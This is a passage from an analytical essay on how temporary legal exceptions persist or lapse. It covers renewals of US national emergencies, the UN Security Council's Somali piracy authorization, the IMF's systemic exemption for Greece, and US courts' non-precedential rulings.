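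The yearly expiry was supposed to be the weaker of two checks. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes the stronger check, which let Congress end any emergency by concurrent resolution, a majority vote in both chambers that needs no presidential signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot use votes of this kind to overrule the executive. Congress then replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a president can now keep an emergency in place with the support of only 34 of the 100 senators.

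Trump's emergency at the southern border tested the new arrangement in 2019. Both chambers voted to end it, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House's 248–181 vote to override him fell well short of the required two-thirds. Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19, and President Biden signed that resolution in April 2023.

Diamond writes that judges often treat a challenge to an emergency declaration itself as a political question that is not theirs to decide. They are more willing to ask whether a particular measure goes beyond the law the president cites. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's global tariffs because they went beyond the law he had cited. A month later Trump renewed the emergency he had declared to impose them.

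### How many emergencies, and how old

The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 emergencies in effect in February 2021, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found 48 in March 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 24, 2026, when about 51 were in force. Ten of the 51 date from 2001 or before, and half are more than seven years old. Counts differ a little because some orders only modify an earlier emergency.

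The oldest national emergency still in effect began on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), justifies a 48th year in one sentence, on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of 1981. A second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, is renewed separately every March.

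Other renewals are just as brief. Trump renewed the September 11 emergency for the 25th time because "the terrorist threat continues," according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. In January 2026 he continued five emergencies with one notice, which AILA's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) reproduces. That month he also extended an energy emergency without "offering any additional explanation," in Diamond's words. The Act also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but Truthout notes that earlier reports found no evidence that Congress had done this properly.

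Julie Myers Wood, who worked at the Treasury after September 11, has described how emergency sanctions against terrorists became permanent. "No one decided the framework should be permanent and designed it accordingly," Wood wrote. Officials found it unthinkable to let the authority lapse and awkward to reopen it, so they renewed it.

A long-running emergency isn't necessarily an abuse. Most of these emergencies exist because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires one before a president can freeze foreign assets or block transactions, and letting the emergency lapse would remove the legal basis for the sanctions. Some of those sanctions are probably worth keeping for decades, but that gives Congress plenty of time to pass an ordinary law. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center made this point about the September 11 emergency in 2017, arguing that emergency powers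 are supposed to last only until Congress has had time to act.

The yearly limit does end emergencies that presidents no longer care about. The 2009 emergency over swine flu and two that Trump declared in 2020, over critical minerals and the electricity grid, seem to have lapsed without anyone ending or renewing them. But a president can easily declare a new emergency, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced another one over the grid in August 2026. The limit also doesn't always work automatically. According to the Brennan Center, the 1995 Iran emergency expired for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but the government renewed it in March as though it had never lapsed.

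### Who has to act

Expiry dates on surveillance powers and on national emergencies both end a power if nobody acts, but in practice the steps needed to extend it are very different.

| Question | Temporary surveillance powers | National emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act to continue? | Both chambers of Congress and the president | The president |
| By what vote? | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end debate | None |
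| With what information? | Hearings, audits and published statistics, though programs and court rulings may be secret | A published notice, often with a reason of one or two sentences |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The power lapses, but open investigations or existing court orders continue under it | The emergency ends |
| How can opponents end it early? | Congress repeals the law, with two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes the repeal | The president ends it, or Congress does, with two-thirds of each chamber if the president objects |

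The first row probably explains most of the difference in results. As Gersen observed, an expiry date means that a measure's supporters have to act to keep it. Supporters of a surveillance power have to win over opponents, who can ask for an audit or an amendment in return. Renewing an emergency takes only a notice from the president, whose own staff can draft it by copying last year's.

### How often the review was real

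A vote in Congress does not guarantee a serious review either. Between 2009 and 2019 Congress extended the PATRIOT Act provisions six times and changed them once, in 2015. The other five extensions only postponed the expiry dates, by periods ranging from about two months to four years.

John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) found a similarly mixed record for expiry dates in other countries' counter-terrorism laws. The UK Parliament passed a "temporary" terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, then renewed or replaced it until a permanent law took over in 2000. Australia gave its intelligence agency the power to detain people for questioning in 2003, with a three-year limit. After a long review, a parliamentary committee recommended extending the power for about five years, but the government obtained ten. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons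 voted 159–124 to let expire two powers that the police had hardly used, but Parliament brought them back six years later.

Research of this kind is mostly case studies, so it can't reliably show how often expiry dates lead to real review. The American cases suggest that review was most serious when legislators had fresh evidence from outside the agency concerned and a power's supporters lacked the votes to renew it unchanged. Both conditions were present in 2015 and absent in 2011.

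### Bills to give Congress the vote

Several reform bills would make emergencies work more like the temporary surveillance powers. The best known is the ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 after the dispute over the border. It would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it, and required another vote for each yearly renewal. A president could still have acted at once, but could not have kept the emergency going with the support of only a third of the Senate. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman would go further and require a larger majority at each renewal.

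The bill exempted emergencies that rest only on IEEPA. This exemption made the bill easier for members who support sanctions to accept, but it would have left all but a handful of today's emergencies, including the one over Iran, under the old rules. Applying the 30-day rule to every emergency would also be risky, because Congress sometimes fails to renew a power for reasons unrelated to its merits, as it did with Section 702. An emergency that lapsed after 30 days would have no court certification to keep it running for another nine months.

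A Senate committee approved Lee's bill, but it never became law, and Diamond writes that later efforts also "fizzled out". Diamond expects that Trump would almost certainly veto any new attempt. Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto and recover the power to end an emergency by simple majority.

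## Exceptions by international bodies: piracy off Somalia and the IMF loan to Greece

In June 2008 the UN Security Council allowed foreign navies to chase pirates into Somalia's waters for six months. It limited the exception to Somalia and wrote that its decision created no new law. In May 2010 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are running out of foreign currency, gave Greece a loan that the Fund's rules would have blocked. The IMF changed its rule for every member and set no end date, and two more countries borrowed under the exception within about a year. The Council kept renewing its six-month exception for almost 14 years, more than twice as long as the IMF's open-ended one lasted.

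### Pursuing pirates into another country's waters

Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any country's navy may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, but only the coastal state may do so within 12 nautical miles of its coast. By 2008, Somalia had been in civil war for 17 years and couldn't police its waters, so pirates who reached them were fairly safe. Its transitional government asked the UN Security Council for help. Resolution 1816, which the Council adopted unanimously on June 2, let countries cooperating with that government enter Somali waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against pirates.

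The non-precedent label, in the ninth paragraph, confined the permission to Somalia and stated that the resolution "shall not be considered as establishing customary international law." Customary law binds countries to practices that most of them follow and regard as legally required. The Council therefore had to worry about how governments would treat its decision, whereas a court that declares its own ruling to be no precedent is trying to restrain later judges. If enough navies followed pirates into foreign waters without objection, some government might eventually claim that the practice had become law.

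Indonesia argued for the clause at greatest length, according to the transcript of the UN Security Council's *5902nd meeting* (2008). Its delegate wanted the resolution to leave the Convention unchanged and apply only to Somalia. Pirates had long attacked ships in Indonesia's own straits, so it had reason to fear a similar proposal about its waters. The delegate urged caution about piracy "in other parts of the globe" and welcomed another paragraph, under which the Council would hear about piracy cases only if all the affected coastal states agreed.

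Other members had similar concerns. China, which could have vetoed the resolution, wanted it to cover only Somali territorial waters. Viet Nam and Libya put on record that they read it as giving nobody any rights in other countries' waters. South Africa's reasoning was the narrowest. The Council may authorize force only in response to a threat to international peace or a breach of it, and South Africa insisted that the threat was the situation in Somalia, "not piracy in and of itself." If that was the reason for the exception, a country with pirates but a functioning government would be a different case, and the non-precedent label would be supported by that difference as well as by the Council's own statement.

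The clause also helped the resolution pass unanimously. Indonesia said it was ready to support the text because it accommodated Indonesia's two principles. Gersen warns that legislators may find a temporary law easier to pass than a permanent one, and a non-precedent label probably has the same effect. Governments that would have resisted a general right to enter foreign waters could accept a right that came with an assurance that it would never apply to them.

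### Fourteen renewals

The UN Security Council repeated the clause almost word for word in Resolution 1838 that October. In December it voted 15–0 for Resolution 1846, which extended the permission for a year. Two weeks later another resolution extended the permission to Somali soil, and EU forces used it in May 2012 to destroy pirates' boats on a beach. The non-precedent label could not prevent this expansion within Somalia because it only concerned other places.

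The Council kept renewing the permission every year, always unanimously, including eight times after 2013, by which time piracy had collapsed. The International Maritime Bureau, which collects reports from shipping companies, counted 237 attacks by Somali pirates in 2011, 75 in 2012 and 15 in 2013.

The permission to enter Somali waters explains little of the collapse in piracy. Warships patrolled mostly on the high seas, where they needed no permission. Shipping companies also put armed guards on board and sailed faster and farther from the coast. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General credited the Somali government, the shipping industry and the international community, including the Council, without separating their effects. He also warned that pirate groups still existed, which gave supporters of the permission a reason to keep it.

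### How Somalia ended the permission

In late 2021, a few weeks before the next deadline, Somalia asked Council members not to renew the authorization. Security Council Report's *Somalia* (2021), an account by an organization that follows the Council's work, describes the negotiations. Somalia argued that piracy had declined, that its own government should take over security, and that the remaining problem was the poverty that produced pirates. The United States, which drafted the renewals, proposed another 12 months. Somalia objected, then offered two. The United States suggested six, EU members held out for 12, and everyone eventually accepted three.

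EU members were unhappy with such a short period. Estonia said it made planning difficult, France warned of a security vacuum, and Ireland thought it might threaten the EU's naval force in the region. In a letter of February 26, Somalia (2022) told the Council that it no longer requested a renewal, because the resolution had achieved its aim and nobody had recorded an attack in four years. The permission expired in early March. Reva and Walker (2022), in *Is Somali piracy finally under control?*, observe that the Council had let the permission lapse for the first time since 2008, and that hardly anybody noticed. The EU force continued to operate in the rest of its area, according to EU NAVFOR (2022).

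Both sides had relied on the same four years without an attack, which could not show who was right. As The Kenya Times reports, France and its allies feared what would happen without the permission, while Somalia argued that the absence of piracy made it unnecessary. Pirates hijacked a cargo ship, the *Ruen*, in December 2023 and took it to the Somali coast. This is weak evidence about whether France was right, because it happened 21 months after the permission lapsed, when attacks on shipping in the Red Sea had drawn warships away. Somalia could also still invite a foreign navy into its waters without asking the Council.

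The expiry date mattered because each renewal needed Somalia's written consent, which the Council had required from the start. Unlike a US president renewing an emergency, the countries whose warships used the permission needed a yearly letter from the country giving up some of its sovereignty. Still, Somalia didn't refuse until eight years after piracy collapsed. Even with an expiry date, a weak government that depends on foreign help probably finds it hard to refuse the countries providing it.

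### Did the exception spread to Libya?

In October 2015 the Council took a similar approach to people smuggling in the Mediterranean. For one year, Resolution 2240 let countries inspect and seize vessels off the Libyan coast that they suspected of smuggling migrants. Like the Somali resolutions, it confined the power to a single situation. It also stated that countries' rights in other situations were unchanged, as was the rule that a ship on the high seas normally answers only to the country where it is registered. As with Somalia, the Council renewed the permission year after year.

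Resolution 1816 applied inside Somalia's territorial waters and depended on Somalia's consent, whereas Resolution 2240 applied only on the high seas and did not need Libya's consent. Under Resolution 2240, a navy still had to make a good-faith effort to get permission from the country where the vessel was registered. The Council therefore reused the structure of the Somali exception (one place, one problem, a time limit and a disclaimer) for a different kind of power.

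The non-precedent label did not stop diplomats from reusing the idea behind the Somali resolutions, and they reused the label too. Its narrower legal purpose was to keep governments from simply citing those resolutions as authority to act elsewhere. A government that wanted to stop smugglers off Libya had to get a new resolution through the Council, and Venezuela abstained.

The Gulf of Guinea, off West Africa, is a closer test because the problem there was also piracy. In resolutions of 2011 and 2012, the Council urged governments in the region to cooperate but gave foreign navies no right to enter their waters, which was the outcome Indonesia wanted. The non-precedent label may not be the reason, though, since Nigeria and its neighbors had governments capable of objecting.

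### The IMF's test for very large loans

The IMF made an exception for Greece by relaxing a rule it had written to limit its own discretion. Each member country's quota, based broadly on the size of its economy, determines how much it can normally borrow. In 2010 the limits were 200 percent of the quota in one year and 600 percent in total. Since 1983 the Fund had been able to exceed its limits in "exceptional circumstances," a term it deliberately left undefined (Schadler 2016, *Living with Rules*).

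The Fund rarely used this clause until the mid-1990s, when investors began to pull huge sums out of countries at short notice. It then made 11 such loans between 1995 and 2002, including one to South Korea worth 1,938 percent of that country's quota. Critics worried about moral hazard, the risk that banks would lend carelessly if they expected the IMF to rescue the borrower. In 2002 the Fund's staff wrote that, with so much discretion, the Fund might give in to pressure to lend to countries that were unlikely to recover.

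The Fund's executive board therefore adopted a test with four criteria. As they stood before the Greek loan, they required a country to show that:

- it had an exceptional need for foreign money that a normal loan could not meet;
- its public debt was sustainable in the medium term, with "high probability";
- it had prospects of borrowing from private investors again before it had repaid the Fund;
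- its program of reforms had a reasonably strong chance of success.

The second criterion mattered most. A government that failed it would normally have to restructure its debt before receiving the loan, which means getting its creditors to accept less money or later payment.

The board also considered whether to count the danger to other countries as a reason for a loan, and decided not to. Many directors thought this would favor large members, whose collapse does more damage abroad, and so would conflict with the Fund's duty to treat members uniformly.

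For several years, the IMF could still use the old clause to make an exception for a single country. It did so in 2003 for Argentina, which could not meet all four criteria. In 2009, a year before Greece needed help, the Fund extended the test to every kind of crisis. According to *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Abrams and Arora, 2024), this effectively closed the old route, although the board never explicitly discussed closing it. Abrams and Arora found no record that anyone considered the old clause in 2010.

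### Why Greece could not clearly pass

In the spring of 2010 Greece was running out of money and had a large debt payment due in mid-May. The IMF forecast that Greek public debt would rise to about 150 percent of annual national income before falling. That forecast assumed that Greece would carry out deep budget cuts in full and could borrow from investors again by 2012. Because Greece used the euro, it couldn't make its exports cheaper by devaluing its currency.

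The Fund's senior staff disagreed about whether Greece could repay its debt. According to the 2016 report of the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, some believed that it could with strong action, and others wanted to restructure the debt at once. A third group doubted that the debt was sustainable but thought restructuring was too risky or impossible in the time left. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and several euro area governments had already ruled out restructuring. The staff compromised by judging the debt sustainable, but not with high probability. Schadler doubts that many of them believed this, since most of the people she interviewed held one of the two opposite views.

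That finding would have blocked the loan under the second criterion, so the Fund added a sentence to the criterion. When significant uncertainty made it difficult to say that debt was sustainable with high probability, a very large loan would still be justified "if there is a high risk of international systemic spillovers." This addition, which became known as the systemic exemption, did not mention Greece and had no expiry date.

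### What the board was told

The IMF's executive board has 24 directors, who represent all the member countries and must approve each loan. On April 15 they received a note with the preliminary judgment that Greece could meet all four criteria. They learned that staff had come to doubt this only when they received the loan documents on May 5 and 6. On Sunday, May 9, they approved €30 billion, which was more than 3,200 percent of Greece's quota and the largest loan relative to quota in the Fund's history.

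The documents mentioned the exemption in three sentences within the routine assessment of the criteria. According to *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (de Las Casas, 2016), the Fund's management had been considering ways to change the test since at least late April. At an internal meeting, some participants worried that changing the policy would make the Greek program look less credible to investors. Staff said they could make the change quietly by putting it in the loan report. Several directors later said they had not understood the change's significance until a colleague brought it up during the Board meeting.

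Some directors then asked for an exception that would apply only to Greece. The Fund's legal counsel replied that the board had no authority to make one. The directors also could not approve the loan and postpone the exemption, because a vote for the loan was also a vote for the exemption. Nobody voted against or abstained, although one director told Schadler of feeling "cornered." The Fund's press release about the loan did not mention that the rule had changed.

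The directors de Las Casas interviewed thought better information would have made little or no difference to the final decisions. That is plausible for the loan, because a payment was due soon and governments had already committed themselves to the loan. It is less clear for the exemption, which only a small group had time to examine. With a week's notice, a director might have proposed limiting the exemption to two years.

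The Fund could have set such a time limit and still treated all members equally. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it raised its yearly lending limit for every member from 145 to 245 percent of quota for 12 months. It later extended the increase to the end of 2021 and then let it lapse. In 2010, however, the directors were asked to choose between an exception for Greece alone, which the lawyers considered illegal, and a permanent exception for all members.

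### From Greece to Ireland and Portugal

Several directors asked the board to return to the subject soon. It did not do so for three years, during which the Fund approved two more very large loans under the exemption, €22.5 billion for Ireland in December 2010 and €26 billion for Portugal in May 2011. Each was more than 2,300 percent of the country's quota. By the time Ireland applied, the exemption was already part of the ordinary procedure. In their first note on the Irish loan, staff told directors that the country met the test because of the risk of spillovers.

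The IMF Independent Evaluation Office lists these three loans as the ones approved under the exemption, but Abrams and Arora add a second loan to Greece in 2012. The Fund also invoked the exemption whenever it reviewed one of the loans. It had used the exemption 34 times by the end of May 2014, all for Greece, Ireland and Portugal, according to a Fund paper quoted on the blog True Economics.

Most of the 34 were therefore repeat decisions about the same borrowers, so the number makes the exemption look more widespread than it was. It does show how little each use required. Mulloy had to make a new decision before every shuttle flight, whereas the Fund's staff were applying a criterion that Greece, Ireland and Portugal now officially met, and after May 2010 they no longer had to call this an exception.

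The Greek program went badly. By 2014, public debt had reached 177 percent of national income, even though private creditors had taken losses in a 2012 restructuring. An internal IMF evaluation in 2013 concluded that restructuring at the outset would have been better for Greece, although its European partners would not have accepted it. The delay also let private creditors collect payments financed by official loans, which left less private debt to write down in 2012.

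### The case for the exemption

The Fund's defenders can point out that in May 2010 its officials feared a Greek default would set off a wider crisis. The collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers had caused a worldwide panic less than two years earlier. The euro area had no rescue fund, so a Greek default might have led investors to abandon Portugal, Ireland and larger countries as well. Some of the experts the evaluation office consulted thought that lending without restructuring was, on balance, the right decision. A review from the Peterson Institute, a research institute in Washington, takes a similar view and criticizes the evaluation office for implicitly endorsing the later removal of the exemption.

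The danger to the rest of the region was real, but the Fund never showed that its loan would reduce it. The evaluation office found no rigorous analysis of how other countries would fare if Greece did not restructure. At the May 9 meeting, a director asked for an update on the wider regional implications and received no answer. Investors who doubted that Greece could repay its debts still had reason to doubt it after the loan, and the same reason to worry about its neighbors.

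The other defense of a general rule is equal treatment. A staff member told the board that a special exception for Greece would break the Fund's commitment to treat members uniformly. A general rule would be open to the next country in the same position. But in 2002 directors had used the same principle to reject a spillover criterion, because they considered which countries would be able to use it. The lawyers in 2010 considered whether the rule's wording was the same for everyone. Under that rule, a small country with unpayable debts and few foreign creditors could cite the systemic exemption but would have gained nothing by doing so.

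A label like the one on the Somali resolution would not have solved this problem. If the Fund had declared that Greece set no precedent, it would have had to tell the Irish government seven months later that another country with the same currency and a similar crisis had received help on terms Ireland could not have. Somalia's position in 2008 was unusual enough for the Council to defend treating it differently, but the Fund would have struggled to explain what made Greece unique.

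### Removal in January 2016

The exemption ended on January 20, 2016, five years and eight months after the board adopted it. IMF (2016) gives the reasons. Delaying a restructuring could hurt the borrower and put the Fund's own money at risk. Because governments normally repay the IMF first, replacing private loans with IMF loans also leaves the remaining private lenders worse off if a restructuring comes later. The exemption encouraged careless lending and could not reliably prevent contagion while the underlying debt problem remained.

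Because the exemption had no expiry date, its critics needed a decision to remove it. IMF staff first proposed removing it in a 2014 paper, but the board took no decision then. The US Congress, which had held up a reform of the IMF's quotas since 2010, also applied pressure. Republican members allowed the funding through in a large spending bill, on condition that the Treasury work to repeal the exemption. US Treasury (2016) reports that the change went ahead "with active U.S. support." Since the staff already wanted the exemption gone, Congress may have affected the timing more than the outcome.

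The new rule still lets the Fund make a very large loan when it is unsure whether a country can repay its debt. The country must now get financing from elsewhere, on terms that improve its chances of repaying and give the Fund's money more protection. For example, it might persuade creditors to wait a few years for repayment. If even a delay would endanger other countries, their governments can provide the financing themselves on generous terms. Concern about contagion can still justify a loan, but someone other than the Fund must take on part of the risk.

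In 2024 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended reintroducing the old case-by-case clause for rare cases in which a country does not meet the four criteria. Staff would then be under less pressure to claim that a doubtful borrower had met them. The office's *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024) also prints the managing director's reservations. A loan under such a clause might carry a stigma that kept private investors away, it could raise doubts about equal treatment, and the Fund might struggle to limit the clause to rare cases. Sean Hagan, the Fund's general counsel in 2010, calls the proposal "very problematic" in the Finance for Development Lab's *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy*.

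Most directors were nevertheless open to considering the clause, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's record of their December 2024 discussion. The IMF has left the question to a full review of the policy, which it did not expect to finish before its 2026 annual meetings.

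## Court rulings declared not to be precedents

The IMF worried that a loan to one country would become an argument for lending to the next. American courts have this problem with every decision they publish, because some later judges must follow it. They therefore label thousands of decisions a year as non-precedential, whereas the UN Security Council wrote a special clause for Somalia. A court can usually keep a decision from binding later judges, but it has much less control over how they use its reasoning.

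### How precedent binds

A federal case usually starts before a single judge in a district court. The loser can appeal to one of 13 courts of appeals, most of which cover a group of states called a circuit, and can then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Judges must follow the courts above them. A published decision by a panel of three appeals judges also binds later panels in the same circuit until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. A district judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

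The binding part of a decision is its holding, which is the outcome and the reasoning needed to reach it. Appeals court rulings are usually final, because the Supreme Court decided only 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026). If an appeals court declares a decision non-precedential, the law in its circuit may stay unsettled for years.

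### Bush v. Gore

The day after the November 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush led Al Gore in Florida by 1,784 votes out of nearly six million. A month later, the Florida Supreme Court ordered a statewide hand count of ballots on which machines had detected no vote for president. Counters were to look for the voter's intent, but counties judged half-punched cards differently. The U.S. Supreme Court stopped the count in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which left Bush the winner. The justices reasoned that once a state gives people an equal vote, it can't value one person's vote over another's by treating similar ballots differently.

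Applied generally, that principle would threaten much of American election practice, because counties also use different voting machines and ballot designs. But the majority wrote that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances," since equal protection in elections "generally presents many complexities." Critics have called this sentence a confession that the decision was unprincipled, according to Ohio State University's *Bush v. Gore and equal protection* (2020).

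The sentence can also be read as ordinary caution from judges who had only days to decide a hard question. The opinion also gave a narrower ground, that a state court with the power to set a uniform standard had ordered a statewide recount without setting one. On that reading, the decision would still govern a similar recount but not a dispute over voting machines.

Lower courts disagreed on how to read *Bush v. Gore*. In *Stewart v. Blackwell* (2006), voters challenged Ohio's use of less reliable voting machines in some counties. Two of the three appeals judges relied on *Bush v. Gore* to rule for the voters, and the third objected that the Supreme Court had limited that decision to its facts. Chad Flanders, in *Bush v. Gore and the uses of "limiting"*, took the split as a sign that the question of whether lower courts must follow the decision would persist. The full appeals court later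 threw out the ruling because Ohio had replaced the machines, which made the case moot.

The ABA Journal's *Bush v. Gore Didn't Self-Destruct and is No Longer 'Radioactive'* (2008) reported that courts were citing the case despite its limiting sentence. The appeals court that covers Ohio later cited it repeatedly when striking down the state's restrictions on early voting and on counting provisional ballots, according to SCOTUSblog. The election-law scholar Michael Morley finds that lower courts have drawn a general principle of uniformity from the case, which requires officials to treat voters equally even in technical matters that previously had no constitutional importance.

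Published accounts of how often courts have cited *Bush v. Gore* seem to conflict. Talking Points Memo's *Bush V. Gore Isn't Precedent, But It Keeps Getting Cited* (2020) put the number at "hundreds" of federal and state cases, while Chemerinsky (2025), a constitutional scholar, describes the decision as rarely cited and of little legal importance. Both could be right, because a few hundred citations over 20 years across all state and federal courts is not many for a famous decision, and the total includes courts that mentioned the case only to distinguish it.

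According to the election-law scholar Richard Hasen's *2012 Voting Wars, Judicial Backstops, & Bush v. Gore* (2013), the Supreme Court did not cite *Bush v. Gore* for any proposition until 2013. When a majority discussed the case in *Moore v. Harper* (2023), it addressed a separate opinion by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, which had no limiting sentence. The label may have discouraged citation, but so may the decision's reputation, since judges who thought it partisan had reason to avoid it.

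### Why most appeals produce no precedent

Federal appeals courts label most of their decisions as non-precedent. In the year to September 2025, the 12 regional courts issued 24,318 opinions and orders deciding appeals on the merits, and 20,885 of them, or 85.9 percent, were "unpublished," according to the U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The label means that a decision does not bind later panels, although anyone can read it online. The unpublished share ranged from 61.9 percent in the First Circuit, in New England, to 92.2 percent in the Ninth, which covers the West Coast.

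In 1964 the federal judiciary's policy-making body urged judges to publish only opinions of general value as precedents, partly because law libraries were becoming expensive to maintain. Unpublished opinions became part of the American legal system in the early 1970s, according to Payne (2008). The U.S. Courts' *Table 2.5* shows the unpublished share of opinions rising from 68.4 percent in 1990 to 87.0 percent in 2015, then falling slightly. The number of published decisions fell from about 6,700 in 1995 to about 3,400 in 2025.

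Workload is still a reason to declare some rulings non-precedential, though storage no longer is. Three judges normally decide each appeal, and the 12 courts have 167 authorized judgeships, so last year's decisions come to about 437 per judgeship, or more than eight a week. Senior and visiting judges share this work, but no judge could write or check a full opinion in every case.

The other reason is that a short opinion makes a dangerous precedent. A judge writing only for the two parties can leave out facts they both know, but a judge writing a precedent has to include every fact that affected the result and word the rule so that it doesn't accidentally decide some future case. If short opinions bound later panels, judges would have to write them all with that care and would no longer save time.

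People whose cases end in non-precedential rulings may get less explanation. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) write in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that unpublished opinions typically contain abbreviated reasoning, which may be hard to reconcile with the courts' commitment to giving reasons and treating people equally. Merritt McAlister observes in *Downright Indifference* that nearly 90 percent of the appeals courts' work looks nothing like the opinions that law students read.

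The official figures look better, since the U.S. Courts count about 94 percent of last year's unpublished decisions as giving reasons. But that category includes any opinion that applies the law to the facts and explains the result, however briefly. Of the 1,157 unpublished decisions that gave no explanation, 995 came from the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, where they made up more than half of all decisions.

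### Can a court decide that its own decision doesn't count?

A panel of the Eighth Circuit briefly held the label unconstitutional. Faye Anastasoff had mailed a tax refund claim in April 1996, and it arrived one day after the three-year deadline. She argued that the mailing date should count. The court had rejected the same argument in a 1992 unpublished opinion, *Christie v. United States*, but Anastasoff replied that *Christie* was not a precedent under the circuit's own rule.

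In *Anastasoff v. United States* (August 2000), Judge Richard Arnold ruled that the panel had to follow *Christie* anyway. The Constitution gives federal courts only "judicial" power, and Arnold argued that the framers understood this power to include a duty to follow earlier decisions. A court that could choose which of its decisions counted as precedent could refuse one taxpayer and pay the next without having to explain the difference. Arnold accepted that courts could leave opinions out of the printed volumes, but he objected to the claim that those opinions had no authority.

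The government later changed its position and paid Anastasoff her refund, although the court had earlier rejected the same argument in *Christie*. The payment made her case moot, so the full court vacated the ruling in December, four months after it was issued.

The Ninth Circuit answered Arnold in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001), after a lawyer cited an unpublished opinion against the court's rules and relied on *Anastasoff* to justify it. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that judges in the 1780s had a much looser idea of precedent than judges do now. They sometimes disregarded earlier cases, and published reports of decisions were often unreliable, so the framers could hardly have made today's strict practice a condition of judicial power. He also argued that courts must be able to choose which cases make law, because writing a sound precedent takes so much time.

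Kozinski's historical argument seems stronger than Arnold's, and the circuits kept their non-precedent labels. But Kozinski did not answer Arnold's concern about equal treatment. A heavy workload is a good reason not to write a long opinion in every case, but it doesn't justify giving two people with the same claim different results.

### What Rule 32.1 changed

Until 2007, some circuits also restricted or banned the citation of unpublished opinions. A ban goes further than a non-precedent label because it stops lawyers from even raising an earlier decision in argument. The bans became increasingly artificial, since lawyers could find these opinions in commercial databases and, from 2001, in bound volumes.

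*Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions* (2006), which a committee of the U.S. Courts proposed as a uniform rule, forbids federal courts to "prohibit or restrict" the citation of an opinion issued since January 1, 2007, because of a label such as "unpublished" or "non-precedential." A party who cites an opinion that isn't in a public database must supply a copy. The committee called the rule "extremely limited" because it left each circuit free to decide how much weight to give opinions with these labels.

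A lawyer can therefore show a panel that three of its colleagues decided the same question last month, though the panel may still disagree with them. The label in the ambulance example resembled the older bans, since nobody could cite the March approval in support of another application. A label modeled on Rule 32.1 would let the rival vendor cite the approval and leave the director free not to follow it. This would give the vendor another argument, but it would also make the director less likely to treat two similar applicants differently without noticing.

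### Interim orders that lower courts must follow

A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Supreme Court to pause the ruling during the appeal. The justices consider how likely the party is to win in the end and who would be harmed more by waiting. They often decide within weeks, with little briefing and no oral argument, and sometimes give no reasons.

These interim orders traditionally settled only what would happen in the meantime. In February 2022, for example, the Court let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had found probably unlawful. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the order was not a ruling on the merits. The next year, he joined a 5–4 majority that ruled against Alabama.

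The Court had already begun to expect more obedience from lower courts during the pandemic. In April 2021 it complained that it had rejected the Ninth Circuit's analysis of California's limits on religious gatherings five times. It stated a general rule in 2025 in disputes over President Trump's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, that May, the justices let Trump keep two officials out of office while they challenged their dismissal. A district judge later reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom Trump had dismissed.

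In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Supreme Court paused that reinstatement because the case was "squarely controlled" by *Wilcox*. The majority wrote that interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases." By that reasoning, the lower courts were wrong to weigh the harms differently when the case did not differ from *Wilcox* in any relevant way.

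Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent that two other justices joined, objected that the only stated basis for the new order was *Wilcox*, an earlier order with almost no explanation. It had one sentence hinting at the merits and two on the balance of harms. Kagan wrote that the majority was "layering nothing on nothing" and would have two poorly reasoned orders to cite next time. Kavanaugh agreed with the result but would have taken the case for a full decision at once, because pausing a ruling without taking the case can leave lower courts unsure whether an old precedent still stands.

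The next day, the government cited *Boyle* when it asked the Court to let it stop paying canceled research grants. Solicitor General John Sauer warned of a "lower-court free-for-all" in which district judges put their own views above the Court's (Howe, 2025, *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants*).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had canceled thousands of grants in line with new priorities. After a trial, a district judge found the cancellations arbitrary and set them aside, along with the directives behind them. In April, the Supreme Court had paused a similar ruling about education grants, reasoning that such claims probably belonged in a separate court for contract disputes with the government. The judge considered that order but decided that the NIH case was different.

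In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to pause the ruling on the grants because of the April order. A different 5–4 majority left the ruling on the directives in place. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both questions.

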